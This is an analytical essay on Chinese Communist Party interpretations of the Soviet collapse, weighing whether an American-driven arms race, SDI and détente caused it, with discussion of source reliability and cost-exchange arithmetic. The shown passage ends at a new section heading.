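# Chinese lessons from the Soviet collapse about arms races, détente and arms control

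## The Cold War events and terms behind the Chinese debate

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, after more than four decades of military rivalry with the United States. The Chinese Communist Party, the largest ruling communist party left, has studied the collapse ever since. Some in China blame the United States, arguing that it drew Moscow into a military competition the Soviet economy could not sustain, above all through the missile-defence programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, and that it used détente and arms treaties to weaken its rival further. Historians dispute this account, and some Chinese specialists interpret the same events differently. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it implies that a technological race with the United States and limits on AI designed in Washington could both be traps.

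### The vocabulary

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up weapons in response to the other, often based on a guess about what the other side has. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building an air-defence system near Leningrad, which the Americans called "Tallinn", and US intelligence could not tell whether it might also stop missiles. Planning for the worst, the United States developed missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target (MIRVs), and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and to the missile defences around Moscow. Tallinn turned out to be ordinary air defence. Wu Riqiang, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, observes in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021) that, as a result, a nuclear war would have done Moscow more damage.

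Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use. It includes measures that only reduce the risk of accidental war, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It can leave very large arsenals in place.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. According to the State Department text in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the agreements of 1972 relied on "national technical means", which in practice meant satellites and other instruments that need no access to the other side's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with these instruments or hide things from them. On-site inspections came only with the treaties of the late 1980s. Moscow had long refused to admit inspectors, and Wu recounts that Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, attached on-site inspection to proposals he wanted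 the Soviet side to reject.

Strategic stability has two meanings in China. In the narrow sense, it is a state in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons, usually because each could absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker. A missile shield over a whole country is destabilising in this sense, because a state that strikes first destroys most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and its shield then has to stop only the few that survive. The other side can therefore reasonably see even a purely defensive system as support for a first strike. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert who works with the narrow sense describes a second school, whose leading figure is Men Honghua of Tongji University. This school defines strategic stability as the overall steadiness of relations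 between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. It has wide influence among Chinese diplomats and scholars of international relations, which may be why Chinese participants often bring general political topics to talks about nuclear weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each superpower only a token system. On 23 March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", a programme to develop the kind of defence that the treaty forbade either side to deploy. The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) still described the programme as research to determine whether and how advanced defensive technologies could help.

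Détente, French for "relaxation", is the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s and, by extension, any negotiated easing of tension between rivals. Peaceful evolution is the Party's term for a supposed Western strategy of ending communist rule through ideas, contact and internal change instead of war. Anyone who believes this strategy exists has a non-military reason to distrust détente, because easing tension brings more contact.

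### From unconstrained competition to the Soviet dissolution

Wu treats the years from 1945 to 1972 as a single period of unconstrained arms racing. The superpowers sponsored a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but neither treaty really limited their own arsenals. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in offensive missiles and was adding about 200 a year. The United States had no plans to deploy more, but it had better technology, and Moscow feared an American breakthrough in missile defence.

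On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I, an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The United States accepted limits on its missile defences in return for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. It gave up rather little, since Congress had no plans to pay for a large defensive system. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, 2,347 to 1,710. But, as the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) points out, it capped neither bombers nor warheads, so both sides could still add warheads by fitting MIRVs to their existing missiles.

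The agreements were part of a wider thaw, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, an online archive, dates from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. The thaw ended in stages. In Washington, a group of outside analysts called "Team B" concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Wu notes that interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War showed Team B was wrong, but its judgement had already strongly influenced the American debate. President Jimmy Carter set aside a framework that his predecessor had agreed with Brezhnev in 1974 and tried for deeper cuts, so the follow-on treaty, SALT II, was not ready until 1979. By then, Soviet interventions in Africa had soured relations. At the end of 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate.

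US-Soviet relations reached their low point in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed new medium-range missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO, the American-led alliance, prepared to deploy its own missiles in response while offering to negotiate. Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. When the NATO deployments began late that year, the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

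Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and began making concessions. He dropped the demand that British and French missiles count in the talks on medium-range weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI tests confined to the laboratory and Reagan insisted on every test that the ABM Treaty allowed. Over the next few years, Moscow gradually stopped making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. They signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which cut long-range forces, in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

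Much of the Chinese explanation's appeal comes from the order of events, in which an American challenge was followed by Soviet concessions, then treaties, then collapse. But that order fits other causes equally well, including a failing economy and Gorbachev's political reforms, and it cannot show how much SDI cost the Soviet Union, if it cost much at all.

Chinese writers who assess arms control today know that the treaties have since fared badly. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it did so each time because the administration in office judged that the treaty no longer served American security. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered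 to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, and that the United States did not reply.

### China's place in the triangle

China entered the Cold War as Moscow's ally. The alliance broke up in the 1960s, and in March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. China had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and American planners were preparing for a Chinese missile force as well as the Soviet one. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a limited missile defence in September 1967, he said it was meant to stop China's future intercontinental missiles. The choice was a compromise with the US military, which saw the system as a first step towards a shield against the Soviet Union.

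Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed the agreements in Moscow. Through the 1970s and much of the 1980s, China was a partner of the United States against the Soviet Union, and it restored normal relations with Moscow only when Gorbachev came to Beijing in May 1989. China was therefore closer to Washington during the years when the United States was supposedly exhausting the Soviet Union, so Soviet strain was no obvious misfortune for Beijing. That strain looks much more like a warning to China after 1991, when the United States no longer needed China as a counterweight.

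China has joined multilateral arms negotiations but was never a party to the superpowers' bilateral talks, and Wu stresses that it has no experience of such long two-sided bargaining. The main reason is the small size of its arsenal. At their peak the two superpowers held more than 70,000 warheads, while outside scholars put China's total at 240 in 2011 and 350 in 2020. In the 1980s China's force was so small that it depended on what Brookings calls "quantitative ambiguity," which meant keeping the number of weapons secret so that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. Chinese and American nuclear scientists exchanged views from that decade on, including on SDI, but these exchanges produced no arms limits. When President Donald Trump proposed three-way arms control in 2019, China refused, citing the disparity in arsenals.

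### How much weight a Chinese source can bear

Much of what is presented abroad as "the Chinese view" of the Soviet collapse comes from people who do not make policy. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang (2025) explains how the Party separates debate from decisions. Officials and scholars argue in internal publications with restricted circulation (*neibu*). Once the leaders settle a question, their decision appears in open publications (*gongkai*), usually as a fixed phrase that officials repeat word for word to show loyalty.

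The most authoritative documents are those the leadership has approved collectively, such as the report to each Party Congress, which goes through about a year of drafting and several thousand suggested revisions. Speeches by top leaders also rank high, as do formal government papers such as *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which China's State Council Information Office (2025) issued in November 2025. Such texts are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what leaders privately believe, and they are often vague. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* gives the example of the Party's goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, which could mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, global reach, or something else. The occasion of a speech also matters, because a leader who invokes the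 Soviet collapse to demand discipline from officials is not necessarily endorsing a theory about missile defence. Counting words doesn't help much either. Wang criticises analysts who inferred a change of priorities because "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one.

Party-commissioned studies are part of the decision-making process. Leaders ask the Central Party School, the Academy of Social Sciences and similar bodies for research before a decision, and sometimes for lectures to the Politburo. A commission is evidence that somebody senior wanted an answer, but the leadership may have ignored the answer it got. The published version may also differ from the internal one.

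Texts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) need similar care. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title that two rival institutions use. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* lists editions from the Academy of Military Sciences in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and from the National Defense University in 1999 and 2015, with the 2015 edition revised in 2017 and 2020. These books show what officers learn. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, considers the series a valuable reference but "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking". But the leadership can adopt ideas from military writing. Wang thinks that the "world-class forces" slogan very likely began with air force theorists, several years before Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, adopted it for the whole military.

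University and think-tank articles are the most plentiful source and the hardest to assess, because some authors advise the government and others, as The Asan Forum warns, are "merely prolific". Wu, for example, urges China to publish the approximate number of its warheads and to overcome its fear of arms control. The article shows that a specialist at a leading university could argue this in print in 2021, but not that Beijing agreed.

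The authority of a text in state media depends on the institution behind it. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, represents the Central Committee's view, but an article under an individual's name does not, even if the individual is senior. Specialists disagree about the cases in between. Wang treats the newspaper's "Zhong Sheng" columns on foreign affairs, whose pen name sounds like "voice of China", as authoritative if often alarmist. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) reports that Michael Swaine, an American scholar of Chinese policy, once called them quasi-authoritative but later ranked them at the upper end of non-authoritative sources. There is less doubt that the *Global Times*, a commercial nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters often quote, does not represent the leadership, though its articles give some idea of the pressures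 the government tolerates and the limits of permitted debate.

Foreign reports of what Chinese people think come last. They may draw on real access and on private remarks that nobody would publish in China, but translation, selection and the reporter's own theory also shape them. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* faults much foreign analysis for using assumptions to "paper over information gaps". Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), which claimed to reveal a Chinese plan to overtake the United States by 2049, drew heavy criticism for its evidence. A report that "the Chinese believe Reagan bankrupted the Soviet Union" needs a named speaker, a date and preferably a Chinese text.

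Chinese statements, however authoritative, also need to be checked against what China does. Xi pledged in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite photographs soon showed that it was doing so. If Chinese leaders do believe that arms racing destroyed the Soviet Union, that belief should have some visible effect on what they spend and build.

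## How the Communist Party studied the Soviet collapse

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union dissolved, the Party's general secretary, Jiang Zemin, said that socialism had not failed but that the Soviet and East European parties had abandoned it. Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* quotes the remark from the opening of a 2006 Party film. Party researchers never settled on one explanation. Over three decades, their emphasis moved from the decay of the Soviet system to Gorbachev's betrayal of it, and then to the loss of control over ideas. Early studies treated the arms race as one Soviet mistake among many, and recent ones barely mention it.

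### The search for deep causes, 1991–2001

Zuo Fengrong's *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2022) is a good but not neutral guide to this literature. Zuo works at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and wrote several of the books under review.

The first books on the collapse came out within three years. Some focused on the damage Gorbachev's reforms had done, others on older faults. In 1996 Jiang called for research into the deep-seated causes and into which of them had been decisive. Wang Daohan, a former mayor of Shanghai close to Jiang, responded by convening historians in the city. More than 40 attended the first meeting, in November 1997. In 2001 the Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties, held a seminar for the tenth anniversary and invited American specialists.

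Zuo says two collections, from 1998 and 1999, sum up the decade's work. The historians did not excuse Gorbachev, but they gave a crucial role to rigid institutions and dogmatic theory. Xu Kui, a former head of the Academy of Social Sciences' institute for Soviet and East European studies, wrote that one man's errors could not fully explain the collapse. Gao Fang thought one-man rule and a privileged bureaucracy, both created by Stalin, had destroyed the Soviet party. The lesson for China was to keep reforming. Scholars at the Academy had made a similar case a few years after the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, when hardliners wanted to halt economic reform. The Lowy Institute's *China's communists guard their future from the past* recounts their argument that any political system's survival depends on its ability to increase national power and raise living standards.

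In this writing, the arms race is part of a misguided development strategy. Moscow wanted to overtake the capitalist countries in heavy industry and armaments, which led to "the excessive militarization of ...", in Zuo's summary of several historians. The post-war race with the United States became "a severe drag on the people's standard of living". The Soviet Union reached military parity, but from the 1970s consumer goods grew scarcer and people queued longer for necessities, until both officials and the public lost faith in socialism. When Gorbachev let more of them travel abroad, seeing Western shops weakened their faith further.

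Zuo's account differs from the exhaustion argument, the claim that Washington forced Moscow into military spending it could not afford. Zuo describes a state that chose to keep buying weapons and did not go bankrupt, but whose citizens stopped believing in it. Zuo also places much of the damage in the 1970s, before Reagan and SDI, and adds that Soviet hostility towards the capitalist countries helped to doom reform, because reformers without outside contact could not get beyond the old system. On that reading, China should want less tension with the West.

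### Zeng Qinghong and the plenum of 2004

According to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, Jiang's ally Zeng Qinghong was the political sponsor of an in-depth study of the Soviet collapse that ran from 1993 to 2004. Zeng sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, from 2002 to 2007. The Party revealed the study's results at the Central Committee's 2004 plenum, or full meeting.

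David Shambaugh, an American political scientist, devoted a chapter of more than 60 pages to the Chinese analyses in a book on the Party's atrophy and adaptation. At the book's launch, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *China's Communist Party* (2008), he described the Party's study of the collapse as a series of assessments that was still going on. He said the official conclusions were, for practical purposes, in the plenum's communiqué, and even more in a long interview that Zeng gave, as far as Shambaugh remembered, the day after the plenum closed.

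Shambaugh's book sorts the lessons into four groups, which The Diplomat summarises with these counts and examples:

| Group | Lessons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 17 | "All features of totalitarianism"; party dominance of the state; too much concentration of power |
| Social | 15 | An isolated society; dogmatic intellectuals; disillusioned youth |
| Economic | 14 | Stagnation; excessive centralisation; bias against capitalism |
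| International | 6 | Blamed on the West: peaceful evolution, containment. Blamed on Moscow: expansionism, an arms race, chauvinism, domination of client states |

The article gives the total as 44, but its four counts add up to 52, so either one of the figures is wrong or some lessons appear under more than one heading. The tally is also a poor measure of importance, since it counts a passing complaint and a central thesis equally. The arms race is clearly one of six international lessons, and one of the four for which the Party held Moscow responsible. Containment, the American policy of holding Soviet power in check, is closer to the exhaustion argument, and the article lists it separately from the arms race.

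The policy that followed suggests that Chinese leaders blamed the Soviet party's collapse on institutional decay rather than American rearmament. The plenum's theme was the Party's capacity to govern. Zeng backed reforms meant to revive local branches and introduce some consultation, townships experimented with competitive elections, and Yu Keping, a leading Party theorist, won national attention by arguing that "democracy is a good thing". Shambaugh saw a systematic effort to rebuild the Party as an institution, borrowing from places as different as Syria, Turkey and the social democracies of northern Europe.

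Research on the collapse continued after the plenum. The Lowy Institute reports that the Party supported a major inquiry in 2008 by Shen Zhihua, China's leading historian of the Cold War, and that staff of the central Party offices voted the resulting book one of their ten favourites. This book is probably the three-volume history that Zuo lists under 2009, which uses archives to cover 28 topics, including the military and diplomacy. Shen had bought his own collection of Soviet documents in Russia in the early 1990s and had presented his findings to Jiang in person.

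### The films and the case against Gorbachev

A rival explanation, that Soviet leaders had betrayed Marxism-Leninism, was developing at the Academy of Social Sciences, where Li Shenming was a vice-president. Li had begun his career as secretary to Wang Zhen, one of the Party elders who pressed hardest for the 1989 crackdown. In 2006 Li's team made an eight-part film, *Preparing for Danger in Times of Safety*, and the Party instructed members across the country to watch and discuss it. The film opens with a remark made in December 2000 by Hu Jintao, later Jiang's successor. Hu said that a very important cause of the collapse, among many, was that Khrushchev threw away "Stalin's knife" and Gorbachev openly betrayed Marxism-Leninism. The betrayal thesis therefore had high-level backing years before Xi took power, and it circulated alongside the structural explanation. The film combines the two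 and devotes an episode to the privileges of Soviet officials.

Its eighth episode deals with the West, and if the Party blamed an American arms race, this is where one would expect to find it. The script, which Chinascope's *Preparing for Danger in Times of Safety, Episode Eight* gives in English, lists five Western methods:

- broadcasting and other media;
- trade and technical aid that steered Soviet reform;
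- human rights campaigns and support for dissidents;
- interference in ethnic conflicts;
- support for Boris Yeltsin and other rebels inside the Soviet party, which the narrator calls the most fatal of the five.

The episode leaves out military competition. The narrator says the West turned to peaceful evolution because it could not defeat the Soviet Union by force, and cites Reagan as saying that wills and ideas, not missiles, would decide the contest. The episode comes closest to discussing economic attrition when it mentions the Western embargo on trade with communist countries, but it presents the embargo as a means of extracting political concessions. It ends by naming the Soviet party's internal decay as the most critical factor. The first episode, in Chinascope's *Preparing For Danger In Times Of Safety, Episode One*, even counts the Soviet Union's rise as a military superpower to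 match the United States among the achievements of the Brezhnev years. It criticises the complacency that followed, with hegemony abroad and a rigid system at home.

By 2011, the twentieth anniversary of the collapse, Chinese scholars had split by field over its cause. Historians of the Soviet Union, working from Russian sources and newly opened archives, still blamed the system, while specialists in Marxist theory blamed Gorbachev. Zuo, one of the historians, calls this the turning point, when the historians were producing their best work but the theorists were winning the larger audience.

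The Diplomat describes a new Party study from that year. It found that Gorbachev had pursued democracy and undermined the Party, privatised state firms too fast, and given up the Party's monopoly on ideology. Giving up that monopoly had let in historical nihilism, the Party's name for accounts of history that discredit it or its past leaders. The study also found that the West had cultivated a "fifth column" of sympathisers inside the Soviet Union. The findings no longer included the arms race or the other strategic errors of the Brezhnev period. The Diplomat attributes the change mainly to the leadership's growing anxiety about protest at home since 2008, with the Arab Spring and the global financial crisis adding to it.

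Other official publications from the same camp made similar arguments. A six-part documentary from the Academy, built around interviews with former Soviet leaders, stressed the amendment of Article Six of the Soviet constitution, which had guaranteed the Communist Party's monopoly of power. An article in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, also cited the Soviet press and privatisation laws, according to the summary in Chinascope's *The Lessons Learned from the Fall of the Soviet Union*. Sine quotes Li on whether systemic faults or Gorbachev's mistakes caused the collapse: "Our view is the latter. It is consistent with the leadership's."

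Chinese scholars disagreed about the collapse, including the West's part in it. In a 2011 book on the United States and the Soviet dissolution, Han Kedi argued that American policy had been much the same for decades and so could not be the main explanation. In Han's account, Washington took advantage of an opening created by the Soviet Union's internal crises.

### What Xi said, and when

Foreign writers frequently quote Xi Jinping's remarks on the Soviet collapse, and they often treat two speeches as one. Xi gave the first in December 2012, the month after he became general secretary. Neil Thomas, writing in Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues' collection of expert commentaries, *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2023), quotes Xi as saying in that speech that an important reason for the collapse was that Soviet "ideals and beliefs had been shaken". Thomas places the famous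 complaint that "nobody was man enough" to stop Gorbachev in the same speech.

Xi gave the second speech on 5 January 2013, behind closed doors, to the new Central Committee. He again asked why the Soviet Union had fallen apart, and answered that "in the ideological domain, competition is fierce". He said the Soviet party had engaged in historical nihilism by repudiating Lenin, Stalin and its own history, and had thrown its own thinking into chaos. In 2019 *Qiushi* published a much fuller text than the one in Xi's collected works. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) translates it and warns that nobody outside knows what the editors changed. The Party theorist Ji Zhengju had quoted the Soviet passage in 2017, so at least that part was already in circulation.

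*The Diplomat* quotes the "man enough" line, in a coarser translation, as part of the January speech, but it does not appear in the published passage on the Soviet collapse. The line does appear in an official source, a 2018 speech also published in *Qiushi*, in which Xi pointed out that the Soviet party had seized power with 200,000 members and lost it with nearly 20 million. "As I said," he went on, "no one was man enough to come out and fight." The Chinese literally means that not one person there was a man.

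Xi's version does include faults of the Soviet system, although The Diplomat says they are completely absent. He called ideology "an important reason" for the collapse, not the only one. Earlier in the January speech he said that without the economic reforms begun in 1978, China might have faced the kind of crisis that destroyed the Soviet and East European parties. Thomas notes that in January 2021 Xi told a seminar that a major cause was the Soviet party's transformation into "a privileged bureaucratic group" that protected only its own interests. The historians had made a similar argument in the 1990s. Later in 2021 Xi promoted a "common prosperity" programme to reduce inequality.

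None of these passages mentions an arms race or the cost of the Soviet armed forces. Xi brought up the army in the January speech to say that historical nihilism had "robbed the Party of its leadership of the military". His lesson is about who commands the troops, and it applies whatever a country spends on its military.

### From speech to campaign

Elizabeth Perry, a Harvard political scientist who contributed to the same commentaries, traces the term "historical nihilism" to a December 1989 speech in which Jiang applied it to the Tiananmen protests and the upheavals in Eastern Europe. Under Xi, historical nihilism became a matter for discipline and law. The leadership made "cultural security" a core part of national security in 2014. The Party adopted a resolution in 2016 to punish words and deeds that distorted its history, and a 2018 law made it an offence to defame revolutionary heroes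 and martyrs.

The films changed accordingly. In June 2019 a Party publisher released a five-part series for members called *Historical Nihilism and the Collapse of the Soviet Union*. In 2021, for the thirtieth anniversary of the collapse, the Party began a national campaign to teach officials about it, and in early 2022 cadres across China watched a 94-minute film with the same title as the series. Li was again the lead author.

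Sine compared the newer film with the one from 2006. Both defend Stalin in similar terms, and the newer one calls accounts of the deaths under his rule greatly exaggerated. It blames the collapse on uncontrolled media, rewritten textbooks, novels and the opening of archives, and, on the Western side, on foundations, exchange programmes, Nobel Prizes and the American embassy in Moscow. It leaves out the corruption and privilege that took up so much of the earlier film. Sine's list of methods does not include military rivalry, and the film approvingly quotes a Russian scholar who ranks ideological struggle as the West's most powerful weapon after nuclear arms.

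Local officials reported the intended conclusion, that they had to attack historical nihilism and strengthen "the ideological security defense line". The year before Xi took a third term, Zheng Keyang, a former deputy director of the Party's central policy research office, argued that anyone who wants to subvert a country starts by attacking the party and its leader, and that the nation therefore needs a strong core leader whom everybody supports.

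Sine sensibly cautions against reading these films as a record of what the leaders think. Xi can hardly have decided that corruption was harmless to the Soviet party, since he was running a huge anti-corruption drive himself. The films may differ only because the leadership wanted its lower ranks to worry about different things when each was made.

### Where the texts place military spending

This evidence gives little support to the claim that the Party blames an American arms race for the Soviet collapse. In *Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, Jie Li (2018) complains that Western scholars have spread many myths about what Chinese researchers concluded after 1991, and this claim may be one of them. Even commentary that connects arms races with the Soviet collapse may not make this claim. The German Marshall Fund's *China is Losing the New Cold War*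 begins with the Party's obsession with 1991 and warns that China is now caught in "an unsustainable arms race" with the United States, but it attributes that race to Beijing's failure to heed the Soviet example.

Two articles translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, show how widely Chinese authors disagree. In a review, Zuo argues that the arms race did real harm and that the Soviet Union was at fault. The film-maker Li Shenming, in *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights* (2023), attributes the collapse to peaceful evolution and a fifth column, and comes close to ruling out the arms race as a cause. He quotes Robert Gates, the CIA director at the time of the collapse, as saying in Moscow that "neither economic pressure nor an arms race" could bring the Soviet Union down, and that only an internal explosion could. The attribution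 needs checking, because Li's standard of evidence is low, and in the same article he gives Freemasonry an important part in the collapse. But he quotes the line with approval, and it contradicts the argument that the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union.

Li goes further in another passage, which describes how hostile newspapers slandered the Soviet army in Gorbachev's last years. He counts among the slanders the claim that the army was a "monster" whose appetite had caused the economic decline. Li thus treats the idea that military spending ruined the Soviet economy as one of the lies that demoralised the country. A Chinese writer who made the exhaustion argument today would risk being accused of historical nihilism, at least by Li's camp.

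Li believes that the United States destroyed the Soviet Union deliberately, and names "economic and financial warfare" among its means. The economic weapons the article describes are advisers, foundations and free-market plans, not Reagan's defence budget. Chinese writing on the collapse covers both the American conspiracy and the damage done by military spending, but mostly in the work of different writers. Those who stress the conspiracy play down the spending, while those who stress the spending blame Moscow.

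This account depends on what people in China have been able to study and publish, and that range has narrowed. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, writes in the 2023 commentaries that Chinese scholars no longer do certain kinds of research that were common in the 1990s, including research on "the budgetary strain created by excessive military spending". Zuo says that the field has somewhat stagnated since 2014. Five volumes of a nine-volume Soviet history came out in 2013, but the other four were still undelivered when Zuo wrote. A former doctoral student of Shen told The Diplomat that new restrictions had forced Shen to move his research away from Russia. Shen still published on Stalin and the origins of the Cold War in 2019. The Diplomat also reports that a dean cancelled a visiting scholar's lecture on Soviet history at the last minute and suggested a talk on "how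 great socialism is" instead.

The absence of military spending from recent texts is therefore weak evidence of what leaders believe. They may have dropped the idea, or they may discuss it only in restricted publications. The work from about 1996 to 2013 is the better guide to what Chinese specialists concluded when they had more freedom to argue, though it reflects the politics of a reforming leadership and is now more than a decade old. The older view can still be published. Zuo's review, which appeared in an academic journal in February 2022, at about the time officials were watching Li's film, ends by calling for the research to resume.

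## Did the arms race bankrupt the Soviet Union?

The argument that the arms race exhausted the Soviet economy hardly appears in the Party's own texts. It is mainly an American argument, which a few Chinese academics have taken from American books. If Washington broke the Soviet Union by announcing an expensive programme, any government with a smaller economy than America's has reason to fear the next announcement. But if the damage depended on how Moscow responded, the lesson is about how to respond to such programmes.

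### How exhaustion is supposed to work

The argument runs in five steps. A richer state starts a contest in some costly new technology. Its poorer rival feels it must keep up. It diverts money, engineers and machine tools from civilian investment. Growth slows and living standards stagnate. The regime then either attempts reforms it cannot control or breaks under the strain. None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. The poorer state may ignore the new weapon or counter it cheaply. If it does compete, it may pay by cutting consumption instead of investment. Even if its economy stagnates, a dictatorship can last for decades.

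Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the response. The cost-exchange ratio is what it costs one side to offset a weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the other side. The extra burden on the responder, as a share of its GDP, is then:

rival's new spending × cost-exchange ratio ÷ responder's GDP

In this example, the larger economy has a GDP of 100, the smaller one has a GDP of 50, and a new programme costs the larger side 1 a year, or 1% of its GDP. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a responding country whose economy is one-sixth the size of its rival's, because some American writers think the Soviet economy was that small.

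| Response | Cost-exchange ratio | Burden on an economy of 50 | Burden on an economy of 16.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the programme in kind | 1 | 2% of GDP | 6% of GDP |
| Offset it cheaply | 0.3 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the economy of 50 matches the programme in kind, it spends twice as large a share of its income as its rival does. If it can offset the programme for 0.3 times what the rival spends, it gives up 0.6% of its income and the rival gives up 1%. The two shares are equal when the ratio of the responder's spending to the rival's equals the ratio of their GDPs, which is 0.5 in this example and about 0.17 for the smallest economy. Below that ratio, the richer state bears the heavier burden relative to its income.

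The richer state controls only its own spending. Within the limits of the technology, its rival decides how much to spend in response. Trying to exhaust the rival therefore works only if it chooses a costly response, whether out of fear or pride or because its arms makers want contracts. Even then, spending an extra 2% of GDP for a few years would not break most states, though it would matter to one already near its limit.

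### American claims to have outspent Moscow

American officials were looking for ways to exploit Soviet economic weakness before Reagan took office. *竞争性战略对大国军事安全竞争的引导与塑造* (Xu Ruojie and Wang Siyu, 2024) traces what the Pentagon called "competitive strategy" to Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who in 1972 described the rivalry with Moscow as a long-term competition. He later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and in 1976 he and James Roche proposed using America's lasting strengths against the Soviet Union's lasting weaknesses in the military competition. Reagan's Pentagon adopted the approach. On Xu and Wang's reading, a 1982 presidential directive, NSDD 32, made exploiting Soviet weakness a basic premise of policy.

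Admirers of Reagan describe a broader plan. The National Interest's *Nuclear No-How* (2021) lists seven parts:

- supporting unrest inside the Soviet bloc, especially in Poland;
- promoting freedom in Soviet client states;
- drying up Moscow's hard currency;
- overloading its economy with a technology-driven arms race;
- cutting off Western technology;
- raising the cost of its wars;
- demoralising its leaders.

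Only one of the seven is an arms race, and the article's own figures suggest that it cost Moscow less than the fall in oil prices. The article cites a tally by Warren Norquist, who put the cost to Moscow of American pressure at $27 billion in 1982 and an average of $63.7 billion a year from 1986 to 1989. The items it mentions are replacements for Western technology, wars, aid to client states and lost revenue from oil, gas and arms sales. The fall in oil prices alone supposedly cost upwards of $25 billion a year, or about two-thirds of the increase. The article mentions no item for matching SDI, the American missile defence programme. It is advocacy, gives no source for many of its numbers and gets the name of Reagan's CIA director wrong.

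The best-known statement of the case is Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994), whose subtitle refers to a "secret strategy that hastened the collapse of the Soviet Union". Publishers Weekly's review found the book convincing and noted that Schweizer had interviewed KGB generals and Politburo members. But The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?* observed that the book relied mainly on Reagan's national security staff, who had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The economic part of the plan Schweizer describes consisted largely of pushing down the oil price and sabotaging Soviet pipelines.

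Xinhua Publishing House published a Chinese translation in 2001. Its title means "How the Reagan Administration Brought Down the Soviet Union", a stronger claim than the original title's, which was only that Reagan hastened the collapse. Xu and Wang record that several scholars criticised the book at a 2007 Peking University conference, and that critics think it exaggerates. Chinese specialists have therefore had both the American claim and a Chinese rebuttal for almost two decades.

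Popular American accounts leave out the oil and the pipelines. Pacific Forum summarises one in which Washington deliberately drained the Soviet economy and Reagan's missile defence, "realistic or not", was the last straw. When Reagan died in 2004, the US military's press service wrote that Soviet attempts to keep up "eventually broke their bank". Arms Control Wonk's *Lies, damn lies and statistics* (2004) called this a persistent myth with dangerous implications.

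Soviet leaders knew the theory too. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev said on Soviet television that the United States wanted to exhaust his country. This weakens the argument that SDI worked by deception, because a leader who suspects a trap has good reason to look for a cheap response.

In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's envoy for arms control, turned the theory into a threat when he said that the United States knew how to win arms races and how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, explain that he wanted to get Beijing's attention and show it the consequences of staying out of talks with Washington and Moscow. Such a threat works only if the target expects to spend heavily in response and would rather negotiate. But Zhao (2020), in *Managing the Sino-American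 Dispute Over Missile Defense*, describes growing public enthusiasm in China for a fast and massive nuclear build-up, and repeated calls for one by Hu Xijin, then chief editor of the *Global Times*. Hu did not speak for the leadership, but a public that strongly feared a ruinous arms race would have given his calls little support.

### The trap in Chinese writing

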